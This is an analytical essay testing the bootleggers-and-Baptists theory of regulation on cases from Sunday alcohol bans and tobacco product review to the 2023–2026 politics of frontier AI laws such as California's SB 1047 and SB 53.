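Philip Morris then had about 51 percent of the American cigarette market, and Reynolds American, its nearest competitor, had about 28 percent. If no company can advertise freely, a smaller brand has trouble taking smokers away from Marlboro. Philip Morris's competitors opposed the law for this reason, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*. Obama presented the signing as a victory over decades of industry lobbying. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* (2009) noted that the next morning Philip Morris's home page announced the company's support for federal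 regulation.

The law may have helped Philip Morris less than its rivals feared. The company's share of the cigarette market had fallen to about 46 percent by 2024. It might have fallen further without the law, but there is no sign in these figures that the company pulled away from its competitors.

### Health advocates on both sides

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the large medical charities were the Baptists. The American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, the Cancer Action Network, explained its support in *President to Sign Historic Legislation* (2009), saying that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and that the Act would end the industry's "unfettered marketing" to children. David Kessler, the former FDA commissioner who had first tried to regulate cigarettes, also endorsed the bill.

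Other advocates thought their allies had made a bad bargain. Alan Blum, a physician who directed a university center on tobacco, suggested renaming the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act". Michael Siegel of Boston University said its supporters spoke of "countless" lives saved because there were none to count. Andrew von Eschenbach, then the FDA commissioner, warned that the agency's involvement might lead people to think cigarettes were safe.

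The critics could point to particular clauses. Menthol stayed legal, although most Black smokers preferred it and studies suggested that it made quitting harder. The Act barred the FDA from raising the minimum age for buying cigarettes above 18, which Congress itself did ten years later. *Compromise or Capitulation*, a paper in a medical journal, added that the Act stopped states from setting their own product standards. It also predicted years of lawsuits, because the FDA had to consider whether each rule was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for contraband. Senator Bob Bennett of Utah voted no because of "loopholes that benefit Big Tobacco" (quoted on the blog Tobacco Analysis, 2009).

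A health group could still reasonably and sincerely support the bill, judging that a law on terms acceptable to Philip Morris was better than several more years without one. Similar bills had passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008 without becoming law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009).

### A product the law was not written for

The Act allowed the FDA to extend its authority to other tobacco products by issuing a rule, and in May 2016 the agency did so for e-cigarettes, cigars and almost everything else. The 2007 cutoff did not change. Hardly any e-cigarettes had been on sale in the United States by that date, so nearly the whole e-cigarette industry now needed permission for products that were already in the shops.

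Adler and colleagues see a second bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition in the push to regulate e-cigarettes. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, urged the FDA to regulate "all currently unregulated tobacco products" and to review them before sale. Reynolds asked for a ban on refillable devices, which it did not make. GlaxoSmithKline, which sold nicotine gum and patches, wanted e-cigarettes to face the same restrictions as cigarettes. Adler and colleagues disclose that NJOY, an e-cigarette maker that would have to comply with the rule, had paid them for a study of the market.

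*E-Cigarette Regulation*, a reply on the law journal blog Notice & Comment, accepts that Altria and health groups both shaped the 2009 Act but disputes the rest of the bootleggers-and-Baptists account. While Congress was debating the Act, the FDA was already trying to restrict e-cigarettes as drug devices, and an appeals court later told it to use the tobacco law instead. By 2011 the agency had committed itself to issuing a rule, and the review requirement applied automatically once it did. The agency also had its own reasons to act, including rising use among teenagers, mislabeled liquids and exploding devices.

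The reply's author knew of no tobacco company that had supported regulating e-cigarettes, apart from child-safety measures. Altria's statements contradict that. The reply is more convincing on the main question, however, because the FDA would probably have issued the rule without encouragement from cigarette companies. Philip Morris had helped to obtain a barrier against new tobacco products in general, and that barrier was already in place when e-cigarettes unexpectedly became a competitor.

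### Twenty-five million applications

The FDA estimated in 2016 that an application would cost about $130,000 for a liquid and $470,000 for a device. Each combination of flavor and nicotine strength is a separate product, so a shop that mixed its own liquids in 50 flavors and four strengths would need 200 authorizations, or $26 million by the FDA's estimate. The total might be smaller because applicants can reuse research on similar products, but the FDA's estimate could also be low. Helix Innovations, an Altria subsidiary, filed an application for nicotine pouches that ran to more than 25,000 pages, according to CSP Daily News' *FDA frustration sees tobacco companies choosing new path*.

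In 2017 the FDA postponed the deadline for e-cigarette applications to 2022. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge in Maryland threw out the extension. The court required companies to apply by September 9, 2020. The health groups acted as Yandle's model predicts Baptists will, watching for violations, in this case by the regulator.

Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit against the FDA, cites the agency's own counts. In the two years to October 2021, the FDA received 25.4 million applications. It turned away about 6.4 million before a full review, granted or denied 1.2 million, and authorized three products. These totals overstate the number of businesses involved, because one company, JD Nova, filed for about 4.5 million products.

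Reviews took far longer than 180 days. Government auditors found that the FDA had spent between 483 and 633 days on the scientific review of each of 15 products it authorized, not counting two earlier stages. Helix waited 179 days to learn that the agency had rejected one set of applications because they included an outdated version of a form. Helix's applications for 45 other pouches, filed in May 2020, were still pending in September 2026.

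By March 2026 the backlog was down to about 130,900 applications. The FDA had refused, denied or closed almost all of the rest. In fiscal 2025 it denied 187,071 applications for e-cigarettes and authorized five products. That year it allowed 47 new or altered cigarettes through the easier routes and turned down more than 650.

### Who holds the authorizations

Most of the denied e-cigarettes were flavored. The FDA wanted evidence that a sweet or fruity flavor helped adult smokers more than a tobacco flavor did, enough to outweigh its greater appeal to teenagers. Companies argued that the agency had not told them about this requirement in time. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. It left a lower court to decide whether the FDA's failure to read the companies' marketing plans had made any difference.

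The companies have done better since. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned FDA denials covering more than 1.2 million flavored products, holding that the agency had unlawfully imposed a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*).

By July 2025 the FDA had authorized 39 e-cigarettes and devices from four companies: Reynolds, NJOY, Juul and Logic, which belongs to Japan Tobacco. None of the small shops that mixed their own liquids was among them. One would expect this result from a review that costs large and small sellers about the same.

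An authorization is also valuable to a buyer. Altria bought NJOY for about $2.75 billion in 2023, when NJOY sold the only e-cigarette with replaceable pods that the FDA had authorized. Presumably part of the price was for the permission, as with Tullock's permits. But in 2025 a patent ruling in Juul's favor stopped imports of the device, and under the FDA's rules even a redesigned version needs a new authorization.

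### Smokers who quit and teenagers who start

Burning tobacco produces most of the chemicals that give smokers cancer, and e-cigarettes don't burn anything. Public Health England, then a British government agency, found them significantly less harmful than other tobacco products. The FDA similarly found that people who used only NJOY's devices took in lower levels of harmful chemicals than cigarette smokers. The effects of several decades of vaping are unknown because the products are too new.

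Evidence that e-cigarettes help people stop smoking has become stronger since 2016, when the Notice & Comment reply objected that most smokers who took up vaping kept smoking. In 2025 the Cochrane review of e-cigarettes, a regularly updated summary of clinical trials, reported high-certainty evidence that they work better than nicotine gum and patches. People using e-cigarettes were about 1.6 times as likely to quit, or three or four more quitters for every 100 people who try. But trials on adults who want to quit can't show how e-cigarettes affect teenagers.

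The share of American high school students who had vaped in the past month reached 27.5 percent in 2019 and fell to 7.8 percent in 2024, according to the National Youth Tobacco Survey. In the 2025 survey, more than two million middle and high school students still used a tobacco product. About 90 percent of those who used e-cigarettes or pouches chose flavored ones (American Lung Association, 2026).

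Whether these facts justify a strict review depends largely on what happens to teenagers who vape. Suppose a flavored e-cigarette leads 10,000 smokers to switch completely and attracts 40,000 teenagers who would otherwise have used no nicotine. Suppose also that vaping is 5 percent as harmful as smoking, and count one lifelong smoker as one unit of harm.

| Share of the teenagers who go on to smoke | Harm avoided by smokers who switch | Harm to the teenagers | Net effect |
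|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,500 | 3,900 | 5,600 less harm |
| 20% | 9,500 | 9,600 | about even |
| 25% | 9,500 | 11,500 | 2,000 more harm |

Nobody knows the true share. Teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later, but many of them might have smoked anyway. Only 1.4 percent of middle and high school students smoked cigarettes in 2024, a record low, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that vaping led large numbers of them to smoke. A parent might reasonably reply that nicotine addiction is itself a harm and should count for more than the 5 percent in the example.

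Health advocates disagree about how to weigh these effects. Clive Bates, a former director of the British group Action on Smoking and Health, thinks the FDA's system has become "untethered from reality", according to Tobacco Reporter. He points out that thousands of cigarette products are on sale but very few authorized e-cigarettes, and he wants a quicker review that concentrates on product safety and marketing. The American groups that supported the 2009 Act mostly want to keep the strict review. They can accept that vaping is safer than smoking and still hold this position, because the Act requires companies to show that a particular product does more good than harm, and most applicants have not done so.

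### The rule loosens in 2026

On May 5, 2026, the FDA authorized four e-cigarettes made by Glas, including the first in fruit flavors. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network objected the next day in *FDA's Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026). An FDA memo published in June gave critics more reason to complain. Perrone reported in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) that, according to the memo, smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely, but mango and blueberry did not work significantly better than tobacco flavor. Juul and NJOY had shown that their menthol products did. The FDA excused Glas from showing the same for its fruit flavors because users have to unlock each device, which the agency thought would keep teenagers away.

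Three days after the Glas decision, the FDA announced that it would generally not act against products whose applications had been pending for more than 180 days. It would concentrate instead on products that appeal to minors, according to AJMC (2026). Some officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the change only the night before, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Industry lobbyists close to the White House had spent months complaining about the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, who resigned soon afterwards. The timing suggests that lobbying mattered at least as much as the new evidence about quitting.

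Altria now wants faster reviews too. In September, its subsidiaries Helix and NJOY asked a federal court in Texas to strike down the FDA's 2021 rule on applications. They say they support a review with "high standards and rigorous science". They also asked the court to stop the agency from enforcing the review requirement against any of their products whose application has been pending for more than 180 days.

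Altria's business explains its change of position. A barrier against new products suited it when it sold mainly cigarettes, but it now needs approval for the pouches and e-cigarettes that it hopes will replace them. AT&T had turned against telephone regulation for much the same reason.

The licensing rule also stopped keeping out the most important rivals, because it raises costs only for companies that obey it, and many Chinese manufacturers never applied. In two seizures at American ports of entry in fiscal 2025, officials took more than 6.5 million unauthorized e-cigarettes worth well over $100 million. Reliable estimates of the whole illegal market are scarce. Nicotine Next's *Regulatory Intelligence Insights for October 6* (2025), a trade newsletter, reports that store sales data miss about half of American vape sales, largely because illegal products sell in small shops and online.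 That figure is only a rough guide to the illegal share, since some untracked sales are legal and some tracked sales are illegal.

In late September the FDA announced that it was reconsidering how it approves nicotine products. Officials want to make it easier for more products, including flavored e-cigarettes, to enter the market legally, according to Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026).

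The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm and other health groups had already sued in July to overturn the May enforcement policy. They argue that it breaks the 2009 Act by letting companies sell products that the FDA has not reviewed. They filed in the same Maryland court that threw out the agency's earlier extension in 2019.

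## What the historical cases show about the model

In all six historical cases, firms that gained from a rule lobbied for it or spent money to defend it, and the rule's details usually suited them. The cases fit less well with Yandle's further claim that a rule needs moral advocates as well as firms to last.

| Rule | Baptists | Bootleggers | Detail worth money to them | Did the case for the rule weaken? | What happened |
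|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana's Sunday alcohol ban | Churches, later a group against underage drinking | Liquor stores | Competitors had to close too | Slightly | Repealed in 2018 after the stores changed sides |
| Dry counties in Arkansas | Churches | Liquor stores in nearby wet counties | No legal shops across the county line | Slightly | Usually survived where the stores paid to defend it |
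| Scrubbers on new power plants | Environmental groups | Eastern coal producers and the miners' union | Low-sulfur coal needed a scrubber too | Yes for the method, no for cutting sulfur | Replaced by a cap in 1990 |
| Limits on ozone-depleting chemicals | Environmental groups | DuPont, from 1986 | A market for costlier substitutes | No, it grew stronger | Tightened repeatedly |
| Ethanol mandate | NRDC at first, and advocates of energy independence | Corn growers and distillers | Required volumes, with older distilleries exempt | Yes, from 2008 | Kept, with record volumes in 2026 |
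| Approval of new tobacco products | Medical charities and anti-smoking groups | Philip Morris | Cigarettes already on sale were exempt | Partly, for e-cigarettes | Law kept, enforcement loosened in 2026 |

The firms seldom paid the advocates. In the clearest case of payment, a pastor in Jacksonville, Arkansas, turned to liquor stores for money when churches didn't give enough.

Two rules ended and a third loosened after the firms behind them stopped paying to defend them or changed their minds. Indiana's liquor stores accepted Sunday sales, the stores around Sharp County stayed out of the second campaign, and Altria turned against the slow reviews that Philip Morris had helped to create. In other cases, the bootleggers lost while still fighting. Walmart outspent the liquor sellers in Saline County, and Congress adopted a cheaper way of cutting sulfur than putting a scrubber on every new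 plant.

Of the six cases, only the ethanol mandate lost its best-known Baptist while keeping its bootleggers, and it survived. This suggests that rules depend more on firms than on advocates, but so few cases can't prove it, and firms may leave a coalition because they already expect it to lose.

The cases provide even less evidence about what happens when a rule's justification fails. The justification for the ethanol rule clearly weakened, but Congress kept the rule. The justifications for the scrubber rule and the review of e-cigarettes partly weakened. Congress replaced the scrubber rule, and the FDA relaxed its enforcement of the e-cigarette review. The ozone treaty's members followed the evidence, but that evidence only ever supported stricter limits.

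### Does the model fit every law?

Yandle liked to say that bootleggers and Baptists are "like termites" and "come out of the woodwork everywhere", according to McKenzie's tribute in the volume edited by Boudreaux and Meiners. Susan Dudley, an economist who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2007 until the end of the Bush administration, makes nearly the same remark in *The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018). Both mean it as praise. But almost every law helps some firm and has a public-spirited justification, so a researcher who looks for the pair will nearly always find it.

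Finding a firm that gains from a law is weak evidence for the model, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose every lasting law would have such a firm if the model were true, and 90 percent would if it were false. Finding one then multiplies the odds in the model's favor by 100 ÷ 90, or 1.11, which raises a starting probability of 50 percent to about 53 percent. Evidence that lobbyists asked for the very clause that helped their firm could be much stronger. Suppose researchers would find this for 60 percent of laws if the model were true and 15 percent if it were false. Finding it would then multiply the odds by four and raise the same starting probability to 80 percent.

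The model's defenders therefore do better to point to its predictions about details. Dudley describes an example from the 1980s, when she worked at the EPA and then at the White House. The Hazardous Waste Treatment Council, which represented waste-treatment companies, opposed standards based on the risk of each kind of waste, because some waste would then have needed no treatment. The council and environmental groups both wanted a complete ban on disposing of hazardous waste on land, which the EPA eventually issued.

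Dwight Lee points out in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* that American carmakers supported the Obama administration's stricter fuel economy standards. They got a single national standard instead of several state ones, and easier targets for light trucks, which were their most profitable products.

Firms may even ask for regulation of their own products. In January 2009 the FDA decided to treat genetically engineered animals as new drugs that needed approval before sale. Dudley's staff thought the evidence of risk was too thin. The Biotechnology Industry Organization asked to meet her and argued that approval was needed to reassure consumers. Dudley notes that its members were mostly large firms, which could handle the FDA's process better than start-ups. The model predicts that large firms will support rules that are harder on smaller rivals, although reassuring consumers could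 also have been worth the expense.

Details of a law that seem to fit the model can have more ordinary explanations. A reader commenting on an Econlib (2014) blog post suggested that enforcement costs might explain why laws restrict the sale of alcohol and not its consumption. Shops are easier to inspect than homes, but that doesn't explain why Indiana let liquor stores sell beer cold and made grocers sell it warm. Details like this, which help particular firms and do little for anyone else, are the most useful for testing the model.

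The model also predicts that a rule will fail if either the bootleggers or the Baptists are missing. A 2016 rule required federal contractors to disclose violations of labor law. Dudley saw no organized coalition behind it, only the Obama administration, and the rule's supporters didn't file briefs when contractors sued. A court blocked much of the rule that October, and Congress canceled it the following March. Dudley concludes that the support was too weak to sustain the rule. However, Republicans had just won control of the White House and Congress voted largely along party lines, so the rule might have failed even with a bootlegger's support.

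Another of Dudley's examples counts against the model. American rules require an independent laboratory to certify even low-risk electrical equipment for workplaces, while the European Union lets manufacturers certify their own. The American laboratories defended the requirement on safety grounds. Dudley knew of no workplace safety advocates who joined them, yet the rule was still in force when she wrote. She classes this as a covert coalition. But if a firm can be its own Baptist, then every rule that a firm defends has one, and the claim that "it takes both" could never be shown to be false.

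The model also does not predict who will win when there are Baptists on both sides. Lee recalls in an Econlib essay that the American Medical Association and the American Cancer Society made the moral case for the Affordable Care Act, while other groups made a moral case against it. Public disapproval of more government control over health care rose from 28 to 50 percent during the debate, but the bill still passed.

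### A statistical test

McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, looked for the pattern across the federal government. They reasoned that a firm caught asking for favors risks a scandal, and that a moral argument reduces the risk. They therefore expected lobbying to achieve more at agencies that deal with health, safety or the environment than at agencies that regulate prices and markets. To test this, they matched the lobbying (1998 to 2012) and campaign contributions of 29 industries with a measure of how many federal restrictions applied to each.

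In the most complete model, an extra 10 percent growth in an industry's cumulative lobbying was associated with about 1 percent more social regulation and about 1 percent less economic regulation the next year. Campaign contributions showed a smaller gap between the two types of regulation, in the same direction.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the lobbying totals include money that firms spent fighting rules. An industry facing many new pollution limits would hire lobbyists to resist them, and the figures would look much the same. McLaughlin and colleagues accept that regulation may cause lobbying but maintain that the result would support their theory either way, so the test is not very demanding. They also measured the amount of regulation, not how long it lasted.

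### The rules nobody counted

Dudley's office reviewed more than 650 final rules in the last two years of the Bush administration, and she describes a handful of them. Like her, most people who write about the model already have it in mind when they choose cases, and they pick rules that illustrate it.

Suppose 100 rules have both kinds of backer, and 60 of them survive for 30 years. Another 900 have one kind or neither, and 540 of those survive. The survival rate is 60 percent in both groups, so the coalition makes no difference to survival. Someone who studied only the 60 lasting coalition rules would find 60 cases that seem to fit the model and wrongly conclude that coalitions help rules last.

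To measure durability fairly, a researcher would have to take every rule from a given period, record who backed each one before knowing whether it survived, and compare survival rates by type of backing. No published study appears to have done this. The closest benchmark is state policies that voters narrowly approved, most of which lasted a century. Ballot measures differ from federal regulations, but coalition-backed rules would need a very high survival rate to do better.

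Dudley offers some evidence about which rules governments choose to repeal. In the first 18 months of President Trump's first term, agencies finished 33 rules with effects of at least $100 million a year and labeled 13 of them deregulatory. Most of the claimed deregulation either reversed recent rules, which firms hadn't yet spent money to comply with, or made small changes such as later deadlines. Officials in charge of finding rules to cut told her they didn't pursue a repeal unless the affected industry endorsed it. They were surprised that banks didn't support major changes to the Dodd-Frank rules.

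Coate and Morris's model implies roughly this, since firms that have already paid to comply have an investment to defend. The model explains less about the Baptists' behavior. Congress also has a quick procedure for canceling rules that agencies have recently finished, so recent rules would have been the easiest targets in any case.

*Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (DeSombre 1995) comes closer to a fair comparison. It covers 13 American laws that threaten to restrict imports from countries that don't adopt conservation measures. Industry and environmentalists had often first fought over whether to impose a standard on American firms. Once the standard put those firms at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, they joined the environmentalists in demanding that other countries adopt it or lose access to the American market.

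According to a library's description, her later book covers major American rules on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries, and examines which of them the United States tried to spread abroad and how well it succeeded. Because she includes rules the government did not try to spread, she is much less likely to find only evidence that fits her argument.

DeSombre's sequence resembles DuPont's in the 1980s, and it adds a reason, missing from Yandle's account, why a firm that fought a rule might later want it extended to competitors. It explains how rules spread, but not how long they last at home. A firm at a disadvantage could also ask Congress to repeal the domestic standard. If it instead asks for foreign competitors to face the same standard, it has presumably decided that repeal is unlikely, so something other than the new alliance was already keeping the standard in place.

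### Other reasons a rule might last

Some rules last because they work. Firms and environmental groups have supported the limits on CFCs for decades, but chlorine in the stratosphere has also fallen, which would have given governments good reason to keep the limits even if DuPont had gone out of business in 1995. The coalition may have helped start the treaty without being needed to keep it in force.

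Other laws last because repeal takes effort. That is a strong explanation for laws that nobody has tried to repeal, whoever first asked for them, but it explains little about Indiana's Sunday ban or the ethanol mandate, which opponents attacked repeatedly.

Or the public may still want the rule. McLaughlin and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 74 percent of American adults said the country should do whatever it takes to protect the environment. They use it as evidence that moral cover is easy to find in environmental policy, but such broad support would equally explain why environmental laws survive without any help from firms. Most of the people who voted to keep Pike County dry presumably wanted the ban too.

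Once the firms that profit from a rule stop paying, the rule should survive a repeal attempt if the public is keeping it in force, whereas it should become vulnerable if the firms are. Sharp County's two campaigns favor the second explanation, though the 2012 vote was close.

### A new argument for each president

Dudley thinks which moral argument works depends on who is in office. Environmental arguments were very influential under President Obama, whose EPA issued rules that burdened coal and benefited natural gas and renewable energy. The first Trump administration was more receptive to arguments about American jobs and security. It worked to reverse Obama's power plant rules, and its energy secretary considered subsidizing coal plants to keep the grid reliable.

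A rule can survive if its supporters find a new argument for it. Dudley considers the ethanol mandate an exception to the usual pattern because environmental groups mostly abandoned it. She credits the farm lobby with replacing their argument with one about protecting rural communities. When the EPA proposed modest cuts to the required volumes in 2017, senators from both parties threatened to delay confirming the agency's nominees, and the final volumes were higher than proposed.

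Support from producers doesn't always save a rule. On its last day, the Obama administration issued animal welfare standards for meat and eggs sold as organic. Organic producers defended them as good for animals and consumers. The Department of Agriculture withdrew them in 2018, saying that it should not regulate just because "some industry players believe that more regulations will help their competitive position". Few producers had converted their farms by then, and Dudley suspects that the standards would have been more likely to survive a few years later, when those who had not converted would have gone out of business.

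This improves the model by predicting that rules will be at risk when a new government doesn't accept their justification. It also makes the Baptists less important, since corn growers needed a respectable argument but didn't need a church or an environmental group to make it.

Dudley adds that the structure of government matters. She argues that an office like her old one, which reviews rules from every agency, has no particular industry to please, whereas a White House "czar" for energy or trade is well placed to bring a coalition together. She has reason to think well of her old office, but her record includes a case that supports her. In July 2008 she sent back a draft rule requiring the recycling of pesticide containers because the EPA had not substantiated the health benefits, even though pesticide manufacturers had lobbied for the rule.

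### Are the Baptists disinterested?

Zywicki doubts that environmental groups count as Baptists. He argues that groups serving the public interest would rely on the best available science, sometimes let other goals take priority, and welcome cheaper ways of getting the same protection. He finds that environmental groups fail all three tests, though he admits that his examination is "more impressionistic than scientific".

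Zywicki's evidence on science comes mostly from *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book by the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg. For instance, the Worldwatch Institute reported that Canada was losing about 200,000 hectares of forest a year, citing a United Nations report that showed a gain of 174,600. Zywicki reasons that honest mistakes would go in both directions, but these errors nearly always make things look worse. He thinks the cause is money, since alarming news brings in donations and good news threatens jobs.

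But Lomborg was looking for exaggerations, so his examples can't show how often environmental groups get things right. Environmental scientists also disputed much of the book. In the ozone case, the groups calling for action had not overstated the danger. Zywicki himself cites the economist Bryan Caplan's idea that people hold comforting or fashionable beliefs when being wrong has no consequences for them. That would explain the bias even if fundraising played no part, and the people who held such beliefs would be mistaken but sincere.

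On compromise, Zywicki describes the Quincy Library Group in northern California, in which local environmentalists and their opponents settled a 15-year fight over logging. National environmental groups then tried to block the legislation that would have carried out the agreement. He takes this as a sign that they were protecting their own power, but they may also have believed that a small town shouldn't decide the future of forests that belong to the whole country. An advocacy group is supposed to press one cause, and the legislature's job is to weigh that cause against others, such as schools and defense.

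The third test is his best, because cheaper methods leave more money for everything else, including the environment. He acknowledges that NRDC backed sulfur permit trading, but calls such exceptions rare.

A deeper problem is that he counts the satisfaction of activists' "personal desires for greater environmental protection" as self-interest. By that standard, anyone who wants anything is self-interested, and no behavior could show that a group was not. Failing his tests might show that a group is stubborn or careless with facts, but a group can be both without making money.

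The better evidence comes from Bertrand and colleagues' study of corporate grants. They also checked whether donors and nonprofits were using similar wording in their comments to express opposite opinions, and found that they were not. This doesn't show that most advocates take positions for money.

Advocates' motives affect how long a rule lasts, because an organization that depends on public alarm has a reason to keep defending the rule after the danger has passed. According to Zywicki, who draws on Lomborg, Greenpeace admitted that many problems it had fought ten years earlier were "as good as solved" while its strategy still assumed the worst. NRDC, by contrast, changed its position on ethanol, though slowly. Neither example is enough to show what advocates usually do.

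### Who writes about the model

Most of the people who have developed the model work at or publish with institutes that favor free markets. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where Yandle is a fellow, describes itself as a source of "market-oriented ideas". It published the volume in his honor with money from the Searle Freedom Trust. McLaughlin was also at Mercatus, and the statistical test uses regulatory data from a Mercatus database. One of McLaughlin's two co-authors was Adam Smith, Yandle's grandson.

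Critics have long accused public choice, the school of economics that explains politics through self-interest, of a conservative slant and an overly gloomy view of democracy. Coglianese makes a more specific criticism, that Stigler claimed more than his evidence supported. The same criticism applies to Yandle's use of the word "durable."

A writer's employer can affect which examples the writer chooses, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, just as a firm's profit from a rule doesn't make the rule wrong. In his *Regulation* article, Lee calls the Cato Institute and similar organizations "freedom Baptists" and argues that almost no bootleggers back them, because a firm can usually gain more by asking for a new favor than by defending everyone's freedom.

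Several firms in the historical cases spent money to reduce regulation. Walmart paid to legalize alcohol sales, refiners fought the ethanol mandate, and e-cigarette companies sued the FDA. Each could cite a public benefit, whether to consumers, the climate or smokers trying to quit. Writers who look for coalitions mainly behind new restrictions can't show whether they are better at adding rules than at removing them.

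## Who supports and who opposes limits on frontier AI

Since 2023, critics of AI regulation have called its supporters bootleggers and Baptists. The rules in dispute apply to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and range from requirements to publish safety plans to limits on how fast a company may improve its models. The Baptists are groups such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which argue that people could use advanced AI to build weapons or could lose control of it. The bootleggers are harder to identify, because the leading AI companies lobbied against binding limits for most of this period.

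### The call for licensing in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could "take that license away". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared such a license to a driver's license. Altman and other executives also signed a statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

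In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", with a section titled "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023). According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he used "Baptists" for the missionaries of a moral panic about AI and "bootleggers" for the people who took advantage of it. He later compared calls for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition (Fortune, 2023). He said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023).

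His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has since cited the "baptists and bootleggers" pattern as its reason for starting a political program. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would gain from lighter rules, so Yandle's model fits the firm and its libertarian allies about as well as it fits their opponents. The firm's political spending also counts against Dwight Lee's claim that almost no bootleggers back the defenders of free markets.

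In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle allowed that Altman's moral appeal "may well be altruistic", but thought OpenAI could gain a first-mover advantage by helping to set standards for everyone else. He compared licensing to the printing rights that Elizabeth I granted to a member of the printers' guild. His main worry was a newer kind of regulation in which companies, officials and advocates meet continually. In a regulatory "sandbox", for example, companies try out new products alongside regulators and advisers. Yandle feared that the companies would learn what their competitors were developing and lose the incentive to outdo them.

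Both writers relied mostly on public statements, which are poor evidence of what a company does while legislators draft a law. OpenAI publicly asked for regulation but lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, according to Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*. Philip Morris had publicly criticized tobacco bills while privately promoting them. Transformer also cites a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that two-thirds of European legislators' meetings about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. Transformer's writer belongs to the AI safety community, but the lobbying is well documented.

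### Positions on each proposal

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt by an American state to make developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. Several of those developers opposed or criticized the bill in 2024, although they should have welcomed it if they were bootleggers. Google's registered position was "oppose unless amended", and Meta's was "concerns". OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz and the industry's trade groups. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, began with "support if amended". After the legislature changed the bill, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

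The next year California passed SB 53, a milder law centered on disclosure. Anthropic supported it and OpenAI opposed it. Meta called it a step in the right direction only after the legislature passed it. In New York, trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed a similar bill, the RAISE Act. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, also criticized it.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it. Low compliance costs, a simple bootlegger explanation for Anthropic's support, can't explain the disagreement, because both companies had already published the kind of safety framework the law would require.

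Most large developers wanted pre-emption, meaning a federal law that would override state laws on the same subject. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported it, and in 2025 backed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed pre-emption. Complying with one national rule is cheaper than complying with many state rules, and developers would save even more if the national rule were weak or were never adopted.

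| Proposal | Supporters | Opponents, or those who sought to weaken it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety groups, Elon Musk | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups; Anthropic sought changes, then leaned in favor | Governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Safety groups, Anthropic | OpenAI | Became law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Safety groups | Trade groups for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft; Anthropic's policy chief criticized it | Became law |
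| Federal pre-emption (2025–26) | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, unions, consumer advocates, most safety groups | Congress has not passed it |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Encode, other policy groups | Several supporters wanted further changes | Revised, not law |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | Sponsors from both parties | Companies' positions still unclear | Discussion draft |
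| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Senator Adam Schiff | Companies' positions still unclear | Introduced December 3 |

Large companies know that rules can favor them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Congress in 2018 that a company of its size "inherently just has the resources" to comply, while a smaller one might struggle, as Reason recalled in June 2026. Yet Meta has been among the companies most resistant to AI rules. As in the earlier example of the $10 million testing rule, a firm does not necessarily want a rule just because it burdens rivals more.

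### Two sets of political committees

Companies' election spending is similarly divided. In 2025 a group called Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has also been involved. Meta set up two committees of its own, each with tens of millions of dollars.

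Anthropic gave money to the opposing network, Public First, which supports candidates who want AI safety laws. The two networks fought over the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, was running. In *The Flood*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, puts spending for Bores at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favorite from the start. Leicht thinks the fight frightened other politicians away from AI altogether.

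AI companies and their investors are funding both sides, and the larger announced sums favor fewer rules, which is a poor fit with a single coalition of firms behind regulation. Anthropic looks more like a bootlegger than its rivals do, since it has backed both a law and candidates who favor such laws. But a company can also support a rule because its managers believe in it, and Anthropic's opposition to pre-emption leaves it facing more state rules than its competitors want.

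### Safety groups against a safety bill

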